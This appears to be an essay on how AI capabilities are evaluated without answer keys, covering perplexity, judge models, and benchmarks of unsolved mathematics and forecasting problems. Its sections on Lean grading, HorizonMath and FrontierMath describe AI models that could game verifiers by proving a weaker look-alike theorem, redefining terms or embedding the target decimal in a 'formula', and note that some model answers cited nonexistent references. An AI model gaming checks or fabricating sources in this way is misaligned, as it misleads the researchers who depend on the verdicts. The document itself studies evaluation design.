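$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

If a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10% to the three correct tokens, its loss $L$ would be $(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30)/3 = 1.46$. A lower loss is better. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity, and perplexity is $e^L$.

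In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing AI developers and setting shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's own record, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. These losses mean that the models gave the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

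These differences look small compared with the change in what the models could do. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but the loss formula doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

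OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by the research organization METR two days later, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

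The cause of the change is less clear. Commenting on METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. This could produce a sudden bend without any lasting increase in the pace of research. This explanation is plausible, and a few months of data after the bend can't rule it out.

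The bend may also be partly a measurement problem. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI admits that it used little test text and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that newer models may predict code better because developers now train them on more of it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against Ord's explanation. He measured the loss of 19 models whose weights anyone can download on code, web pages and other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three kinds of text gave strongly correlated results, and his conclusions didn't depend on which he used. This suggests that testing on code isn't a serious problem in general, though OpenAI's models and test text could be different.

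### What loss leaves out

A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on the models' confidence.

Suppose each item on a test has two possible next tokens. Model A's preferred token is correct 90% of the time, but it always gives that token a probability of 60%. Model B's preferred token is correct 80% of the time, and it always gives that token a probability of 80%. Model B gets the better score despite being less accurate, because its loss is lower (0.50 against 0.55). That score is partly deserved, since Model B's confidence matches its accuracy. But a buyer who only sees the preferred token would be better off with Model A.

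Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Don't Worry About the Vase* makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart but which had similar losses, so a buyer who relied on loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

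Ivanov estimated how much capability can grow without a change in loss. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. He cautions that the result may not apply to closed models. His estimate also required benchmark scores, so this test of loss, a label-free measure, relied partly on answer keys.

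Even the overall trends can differ. OpenAI's loss shows a sharp bend in 2026, while the Epoch index and another capability measure don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Loss wouldn't capture this difference, because it measures each prediction without letting the model reason first.

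### Why companies' losses cannot be ranked

In December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Both companies' curves go down over time, but their heights can show which company is ahead only if both losses were measured on the same text and counted the same way.

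The choice of text matters because some text is easier to predict. The same model will have a lower loss on a codebase full of repeated patterns than on one with less repetition. If one company reports a loss of 0.70 on its private code and another reports 0.80 on its own, the second might still have the better model. Outsiders can't check which is better, because they have neither the text nor access to the models as they were straight after pretraining.

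Losses per token are also hard to compare when models divide the same text into tokens differently. Suppose Model A divides a document into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. Model B divides the same document into 800 longer tokens and has a loss of 0.95 per token, for a total of 760. Model B predicted the document better, even though its loss per token is higher.

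*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by putting both models' scores on a common token count. The total for Model B is

$$\text{Total loss}_B = n_B \times \ln(\text{PPL}_B)$$

where $n_B$ is its number of tokens and $\text{PPL}_B$ is its perplexity. Dividing Model B's total by Model A's 1,000 tokens gives 0.76, which can be compared directly with Model A's 0.80. The correction is easy, but it requires both models to predict the same document. It can't make losses on two private codebases comparable.

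A shared public text would solve that problem, but developers could train on it. Ivanov avoided this by using text newer than any of the models, but he could run the models himself because their weights were public. For closed models, a neutral body could keep the text secret and test each company's model, as NIST did with DARPA's recordings. It would have to replace the text regularly as companies trained new models on newer data.

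Developers might also have a reason to make their losses look worse. Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such a limit, a company would want a loss just high enough to be allowed to continue. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how this could go wrong. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it was otherwise.

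## Why label-free methods are still tested against human labels

Researchers usually show that a label-free method works by testing it on questions that already have labels. *Circe* and the Internal Coherence Maximization paper both do this. Jang and colleagues tested their method partly on safety judgements that people had labelled.

Agreement with an answer key is good evidence that a label-free method works on similar questions, but an evaluator could have used the key for those. The method is most needed for questions that nobody can answer. Because these have no key to compare it with, its users have to assume that it works there too.

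The circularity does little harm when the labelled and unlabelled items are alike. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, 2027) studied conversations between people and a chatbot that helped them think about their careers. They compared language models' labels with those of human coders, separately for each kind of label, and then had the models label all 17,930 turns. A person with enough time could have labelled any of these turns, so the models probably did about as well on the turns people hadn't labelled. The circularity becomes a problem when the unlabelled items are harder than the labelled ones or differ in some other way.

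### How judge models earned trust

According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), reference-free judges came into wide use once their verdicts agreed well enough with people's on many open-ended tasks. Developers then used the verdicts to compare models, reward them in training and filter synthetic data. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues say people still have to label some answers to measure how good a judge is, and ask how few labels would be enough.

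The human part of the check can be small. For *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper's agreement figures therefore mostly show how well a judge agrees with another model, which the researchers admit is "a real weakness". A judge could do well on this test by making the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels.

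### Judges with and without the key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a judge depends on the answer key. They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, and computed the answers from 45,441 experimental records. The open model Qwen3-14B answered every question in six ways: from memory, with each of four kinds of literature search, and with search plus queries to the database of records. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right.

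Since most answers were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the key 79.6% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this sort of empty agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge passed the same number of answers at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that rejects everything gets. Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 23.0% of the answers and agreed with the key on 84.9%. Chance agreement would be $0.204 \times 0.230 + 0.796 \times 0.770 = 0.66$, so κ is about $(0.849 - 0.66)/(1 - 0.66) = 0.56$.

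| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved passages and queries | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | The key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved passages and queries | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Nothing | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

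The retrieved passages hardly helped Claude, because eight passages aren't enough to calculate the median of hundreds of papers. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B ranked the memory-only set-up first, although that set-up was the least accurate of the six, at just 4.2%.

Claude had the most trouble judging the set-up that could query the database. Without the key or the queries, Claude accepted 46.6% of that set-up's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the set-ups that searched the literature. It estimated the database set-up's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. When Claude could also see the queries, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of 52.2% was close to the true figure, and anyone who compared only the totals would have thought Claude was a reliable judge.

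An evaluator could try to correct for the judge's known error rates. If a judge passes a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a reported accuracy of $r$ implies a true accuracy of $(r-f)/(t-f)$. Across all six set-ups, Claude without the key had $t = 69.3\%$ and $f = 11.1\%$, and the formula turns its reported 23.0% into the correct 20.4%. But applying the same rates to the database set-up turns the reported 66.4% into 95%, which is much further from the truth.

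*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes judges' error rates in the estimate and lets them vary across parts of a test, which should help with this problem. But someone still has to measure or assume those rates, and the solar-cell results suggest that rates measured on one kind of answer may be badly wrong for another.

Han and colleagues conclude that reliable grading in this field requires a precomputed key. This conclusion may be too strong, because they didn't test a judge that could run its own queries on the records.

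### Matching an answer is easier than judging it

Judging is much easier with a correct answer to compare against. In answer matching, a model answers a question in its own words, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as the stored answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025) compared this with judging without the stored answer. They used Scott's π to measure agreement between graders. It is like κ but estimates chance agreement from the two graders' combined rates.

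On MATH, a set of competition problems that software can mark, DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the stored answer and 0.72 without it. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version, about 400 times smaller, reached 0.97 with the answer, far better than DeepSeek V3 did without it.

People graded the responses to two harder tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Reference-free judges did worse. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted answers that people had marked wrong.

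But the questions were so specialized that the human graders could only compare responses with the stored answers. If a stored answer was wrong, a model judge that graded the response correctly would usually have been marked wrong for disagreeing with the human graders. The experiment is good evidence that models can match responses to stored answers, but it can't show that a judge is more accurate than the answer key.

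Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for any network containing a loop. A program can easily check a response for a loop, but matching the response to a reference network can mean deciding whether two large networks have the same structure, which can be very hard. An evaluator with a good verifier needn't require an answer key just because keys help judges on other tasks.

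### When the labels are opinions

Some human labels record opinions that nobody has checked. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who rated it first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

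Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% when the researcher whose ratings supplied the label was strongly confident. The benchmark uses only these confident ratings, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. It also limits how often a proposal can appear, which leaves 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside the discussion matched the labels 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of human accuracy.

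The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests, so 60% is only just better than chance. Fable 5's score fell to 48% at low reasoning effort. No other model tested did clearly better than chance.

Some of the models' failures look like plain mistakes, such as changing a stated probability by up to 25 percentage points when the order of two proposals was swapped. But nobody carried out the proposed research, so when a model disagrees with a label, its judgement could be worse or better than the researcher's. The benchmark can show whether a model would be a good substitute for a researcher's feedback, but it can't show whether a model has surpassed the researchers, because one with better taste than all ten might still score below 77%.

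### How many labels a judge can save

Evaluators often let a judge grade everything and use a small number of true labels to correct for its errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a judge passes 85% of a model's 10,000 answers. The evaluator gets true labels for 200 randomly chosen answers and finds that the judge's pass rate on these is five points too high. The corrected estimate is 80%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which is based on only 200 labels, so more verdicts from the judge would barely reduce it.

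How much the judge helps depends on $\rho$, the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting, the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If $\rho^2$ is one half, 500 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels alone. By the theorem, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model is.

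This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose both are right 90% of the time, so over 1,000 answers each makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the evaluator needs about 560 labels instead of 1,000. At worst, the judge passes everything. It still agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information, so they save no labels.

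The theorem applies when scores are pass-or-fail, the labeled answers are a random sample, and the correction is right on average and doesn't rely on a detailed model of the questions. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, though only for the standard method of correction. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed to as little as a quarter. But in experiments with MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, pass-or-fail judges reduced the labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

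They also show that an agreement rate, the usual evidence for a judge, can be misleading. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so in the worst case an evaluator can't be sure which of two models is better unless they are more than 30 points apart. But a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, with random errors, ranked the models almost perfectly. An evaluator needs to know whether a judge's errors favour some models, which a single agreement rate doesn't show.

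### Testing beyond what people can answer

One way to avoid depending on human labels is to ask questions whose answers will become known later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models a snapshot of the scientific literature from 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

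Comparing proposals with later papers shows what researchers did next, which may not be what they should have done. A proposal that matches no later paper could be a bad idea or a missed opportunity. The later papers couldn't settle this alone, so the team also used human judgement, through blinded expert review, to help settle it. The proposals that shared no idea with a human paper did worst in that review.

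Experiments can give a more direct answer. *rTaste* (2026) had models read a recent paper, propose five inexpensive experiments and predict the results, then compared those predictions with what happened. Such a test can include questions that no expert could have answered beforehand, so it is about the best evidence available. But it only works for questions that an experiment or event will settle soon. A method that succeeds on one-year forecasts may not work on thirty-year ones.

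Researchers can also hide known answers from a weak judge, which stands in for people trying to grade a stronger model. The solar-cell study did this, as did the peer prediction experiments, in which very small models helped score much larger ones. If a method fails here, there is little reason to trust it on harder questions. A success shows that the method can work across a gap in ability, but the models may have learned the known answers in training. On a question that nobody has solved, all the models might make the same mistake.

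Planting errors in an answer tests whether a method gives a lower score when the answer gets worse. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the original answer was right. For example, reversing an inequality in the middle of a long attempted proof will almost never improve it, so the score should fall. However, people can only plant errors they think of, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method would catch subtler mistakes that a very capable model might make.

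Dorner and colleagues corrected some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on MMLU to create fictitious models that were certain to be better, then marked them all against GPT-4's answers. The resulting ranking was badly wrong, even though GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions. To see why, suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and two models get those 80 right plus some of the others, for totals of 85 and 95. Measured against the judge's answers, the first model scores 95 and the second only 85, because a model is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

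Mathematical proofs about a scoring rule can hold however hard the questions are. For instance, two contradictory forecasts can't both be right, even if no person could have made better ones. But a contradiction only proves that a model has made an error. An evaluator needs stronger assumptions to conclude that an answer is probably right, and even peer prediction's guarantee covers only honesty.

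### What has to come from outside

To estimate models' accuracy, an evaluator logically needs some information from outside their answers. In the earlier example of three models, agreement rates alone couldn't distinguish mostly right models from mostly wrong ones, however many questions they answered, so the evaluator had to assume that the models did better than chance.

That assumption isn't a label, so the logical requirement is fairly weak. An evaluator needs some fact or assumption that connects the scores to the truth, but it doesn't have to be a human verdict on each answer. Han and colleagues computed theirs from measurements, and the *rTaste* researchers got theirs from experiments.

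Researchers still test label-free methods against human labels largely out of institutional habit. They can download a labelled benchmark for free, and reviewers can understand an agreement figure in seconds. But human judgement is necessary when the question is what people want. A hospital that wants to know whether its patients find an answer clear has to ask patients at some point, because it is trying to measure their opinion.

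Research proposals fall somewhere in between. Baig and colleagues think human data will probably remain necessary for judging safety research, because the value of that research is so hard to verify. That seems right for work on risks from systems that don't exist yet. But their proposals describe empirical projects that could be carried out. The human-written ones they started from were meant to take four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would cost up to $3 million before salaries. The results would show which predictions were right and which methods worked, though people would still have to decide which findings mattered most.

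## Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

Some benchmarks consist of unsolved problems, so they have no answer key. A model can't have memorized the solutions, and a correct solution is useful in itself. But people still have to pick problems worth solving, and someone or something has to check whether a proposed solution is right. How much of this work people do varies a lot between benchmarks.

### Questions that Stack Exchange never answered

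Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a test from 500 questions that people had asked on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, without getting an answer. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and cut them down in three stages:

1. Simple rules removed about 99% of the questions. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes to suggest real interest. This left 33,916.
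2. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and a second model, o4-mini, judged the question and the attempt. The team kept questions that o4-mini considered clear, objective and solvable in principle, but that GPT-4o had probably gotten wrong. This left 7,685.
3. Reviewers with PhD-level training looked at the remaining questions alongside three models' answers and chose 500. For many sites, they simply took the top-ranked questions.

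Stack Exchange users therefore did much of the selection for free, by posting questions and voting on them. Votes are an imperfect guide to difficulty, and Nie and colleagues admit that some questions may be unanswered only because few people tried them.

To avoid having experts read every answer, the team built validators, sequences of prompts that direct language models to look for reasons to reject an answer. In the main version, a model infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real one. It then checks the facts and logic, and finally the answer as a whole. Each check runs three times, and a single rejection fails the answer.

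The team needed an answer key to measure how well the validators worked, so it tested them on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam with the stored answers hidden. The most precise validator required two models to approve an answer, and 40% of the answers it passed were correct. The published rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct, and that the validator passed 40 answers, including 16 correct ones, and rejected the other 49 correct ones. Its verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 87% for a validator that rejected every answer.

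A filter like this can still save experts a lot of reading, though it rejects three quarters of the correct answers. It is much less useful for ranking models. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six different validators, four of the models came first at least once. The team therefore ranks models only by answers that people have confirmed.

On the unsolved questions, o3-pro did best, with 75 answers (15%) that passed the main validator. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one passing answer. Experts and the people who had asked the questions checked 91 of these and confirmed correct answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. That is about 11%, far below the best validator's 40% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gap may partly exist because people could check more of the wrong answers, since it is often easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. But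 the validators also missed nonexistent references in many of the wrong answers.

In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed 10 solved questions and only nine models, all from 2025. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, at 17.6%, but no confirmed answers, either because its answers were wrong or because nobody had checked them. Models can produce answers much faster than qualified volunteers can read them.

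### A program for each problem

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from Epoch AI, includes only mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. One of them asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, a computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial has this property, but no known technique could find one.

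Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even a problem in the lowest of four tiers must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier would interest the typical mathematician in any field. Epoch launched a pilot with 14 problems in early 2026 and had expanded the set to 50 by the end of July.

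Each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers are simple, such as a program that puts whole numbers into an equation and checks that both sides match. Others can only provide strong evidence that an answer is correct. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every positive integer, no program can test them all. The model instead submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large integers for which nobody knows a construction. Epoch tests the verifiers on easier versions of the problems that have known solutions.

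Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help cover its costs. It says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and verifiers take so much work. Anyone can buy access, but Epoch doesn't publish the price. A buyer who solves a problem has to tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the result. As of September 2026, OpenAI was still the only buyer.

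This arrangement is better than the one for the original FrontierMath, because Epoch owns the new benchmark and has no solutions to leak. OpenAI can use the verifiers to check its own attempts quickly. Still, Epoch's only customer for the verifiers is OpenAI, whose models Epoch tests.

Epoch counts an accepted solution in its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. The first solution came in March 2026, when two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019 and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to write up the solution for publication, and that three other model set-ups could solve the problem at least some of the time.

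In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving a second problem, which was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A team of three people and Claude found it. The matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A program can quickly check a solution by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

A verifier can't determine who deserves credit for a solution. Another team found a polynomial for M23 that same month, but one of its members said that nobody could sharply separate the human reasoning from the AI's, so Epoch credited the people. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and applied it to several. The count of AI solutions is at least two, and higher if it includes these collaborations.

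Verifiers can also be faulty, like the original FrontierMath's answer key. In July, Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions. One of them, which the pilot had presented as its example of a possible breakthrough, asked for an algorithm to recognize knots that can be undone by passing the string through itself once. Epoch has also withdrawn two problems that it decided weren't significant enough. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, board member Daniel Litt warns that some verifiers may test something weaker than the problem asks, or have flaws that a model can exploit. He concludes that "Human review will still be essential."

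### What a verifier leaves out

A program can check an object it is given, but it usually can't check that no such object exists. Dan Romik, another board member, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. A program could check a disproof that consisted of a single zero off the line, but a proof would have to rule out every such zero, so it wouldn't fit the benchmark.

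This favours problems that ask for a counterexample, a record-breaking construction or an algorithm, so the benchmark leans towards combinatorics and number theory. Much of mathematics consists of proving general statements or developing theories, and a verifier of this kind can't test either. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that their verifiers could accept. In a set of 50, even a perfect model might solve only 30 to 45, and nobody would know when it had reached the limit.

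The Manchester mathematician Thomas Bloom, who is also on the board, suspects that AI may be especially good at finding concrete constructions. One plausible reason is that tasks with quick, objective checks meet most of Wei's conditions for easy training. Solving such problems is real mathematical progress, but a model that solves them may be less good at the rest of a mathematician's work.

HorizonMath, a similar benchmark with 101 problems, uses some checks that fall short of proof. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that some HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a long decimal. A formula passes if it matches the decimal to high precision. A language model then looks for cheating, such as a "formula" that contains the decimal itself. HorizonMath acknowledges that these formulas are conjectures until somebody proves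 them, and close matches can be coincidences. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not a whole number.

Adamczewski and Bloom have a rival benchmark to promote, but their criticism seems fair. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, requires a proof. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For the benchmark, Bloom selected the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. It has 68 conjectures, and a model can solve each one by proving or disproving it, so the test is fair even if a conjecture is false.

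### How Lean grades a proof

The model has to write its proof in Lean, which means reducing every line of the argument to extremely basic steps, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. The part of Lean that checks these steps is called the kernel. Grading in FrontierMath Erdős works as follows:

1. Before the test, Bloom and Epoch fix an official Lean statement of the conjecture.
2. The model works without internet access, for up to 72 hours and $300, and submits a file of Lean code.
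3. A program called Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, checks that the theorem in the file is identical to the official one. Every definition it relies on must be identical too, and the proof may assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
4. The kernel checks the whole proof again from scratch.

Without the third step, a model could prove an easier theorem that only looks like the conjecture, or redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial.

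When Lean checks a proof, nobody has to read it to grade it. By contrast, First Proof (2026) brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days in October to grade ordinary written proofs from five AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had already solved. At $95 an hour and eight hours a day, their time would cost about $45,600, and the next batch will need reviewers again. But the reviewers also judged whether the proofs were clear and credited earlier work, which Lean can't do. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

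GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures in the first official run, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing, so the test was expensive to run even though grading was cheap.

Writing a proof in Lean can also be much harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on unit distances. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. On this benchmark, a model could find a correct argument and still score zero because it ran out of money while formalizing it.

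This burden is shrinking quickly. Quanta reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means the same as the original question. In FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 formal statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch says errors may remain and has been looking for more experts to review the statements.

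Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, a word with several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Both proofs were valid, but Lean could not determine which meaning Erdős intended.

A result from December 2026 shows what this human check involves. An OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. Epoch's Open Problems had included a problem that amounted to disproving the conjecture. Lean accepted a proof that a counterexample exists.

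If the formal statement had required only a smooth four-dimensional space that isn't equivalent to the sphere, a four-dimensional doughnut would have satisfied it, and Lean would have accepted a proof that has nothing to do with the conjecture. A reader has to check that the statement also requires the topology of a sphere, and that "smooth" and "equivalent" have their usual definitions. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) first examines whether the statement matches the conjecture without hidden assumptions.

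Lean has checked only part of the work. The papers show that there are infinitely many such spaces, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers just one counterexample. OpenAI also gave two arguments. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, writes that only one has a Lean proof, and jokes that the other, which builds on Morrison's own research, may therefore be nonsense.

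Checking a formal statement takes far less work than checking a proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, though Quanta puts the share at about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If the 42% figure is right, there are about 156 statements to read. One of the most important, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is stated in nine lines using the standard library's definition of the function, while the accompanying paper is 199 pages. A statement that needs many new definitions would take longer to check, because an error in any of them could change its meaning.

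### When events supply the answers

In a forecasting benchmark, models estimate the probability of a future event, such as a central bank raising interest rates at its next meeting. The outcome later provides the correct answer. People have to write each question so that the outcome will be clear, but a program can do the scoring if an official record shows what happened.

An evaluator can't score a forecast until the question resolves. If that takes a year, the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. For instance, Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems in September 2026 and was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on office work in November. Questions about next week give quicker results, but a model that is good at these may be poor at long-range forecasts. An evaluator can also avoid the wait by using events that have already happened, but only after the model's training data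 ended. The model must then have no way to look up the outcome, and the evaluator has to trust the developer's account of when the training data ended.

Forecasting tests also need a lot of questions, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Suppose that each event has about a 50% chance of happening. One model always gives the true probability, and another is always off by an amount $e$. The second model's Brier score, which squares each error, will be worse by $e^2$ on average, but on any one question luck makes the difference vary with a standard deviation of about $e$. For the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the number of questions must be about

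$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,e}{e^2}\right)^2 = \frac{3.84}{e^2}$$

This comes to 384 questions if the second model is off by ten percentage points, and about 1,540 if it is off by five.

Separating two models that both make errors is much harder. If one is typically off by ten points and the other by eight, in unrelated directions, the same method gives about 4,900 questions. Even that figure assumes the events are independent. Fifty questions about the same election aren't fifty separate tests, because one surprise can decide most of them. A forecasting benchmark of a few hundred questions can therefore identify a poor forecaster but can't reliably rank two good ones.

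### Which of these are label-free

In the strict sense, a benchmark is label-free only if people supply no answers or grades for the items tested.

| Benchmark | What people do for each question | What decides whether an answer is right | Strictly label-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UQ | Ask it, vote on it and review it | People, after models screen the answers | No |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Choose it and write a verifier | The verifier, then a mathematician | No |
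| HorizonMath | Choose it and set up a check | The check, plus a model that looks for cheating | Not quite |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Choose it and review its formal statement | Lean, through Comparator | Yes |
| Forecasting | Write it and say how it will resolve | The event | Yes, if the outcome is clear |

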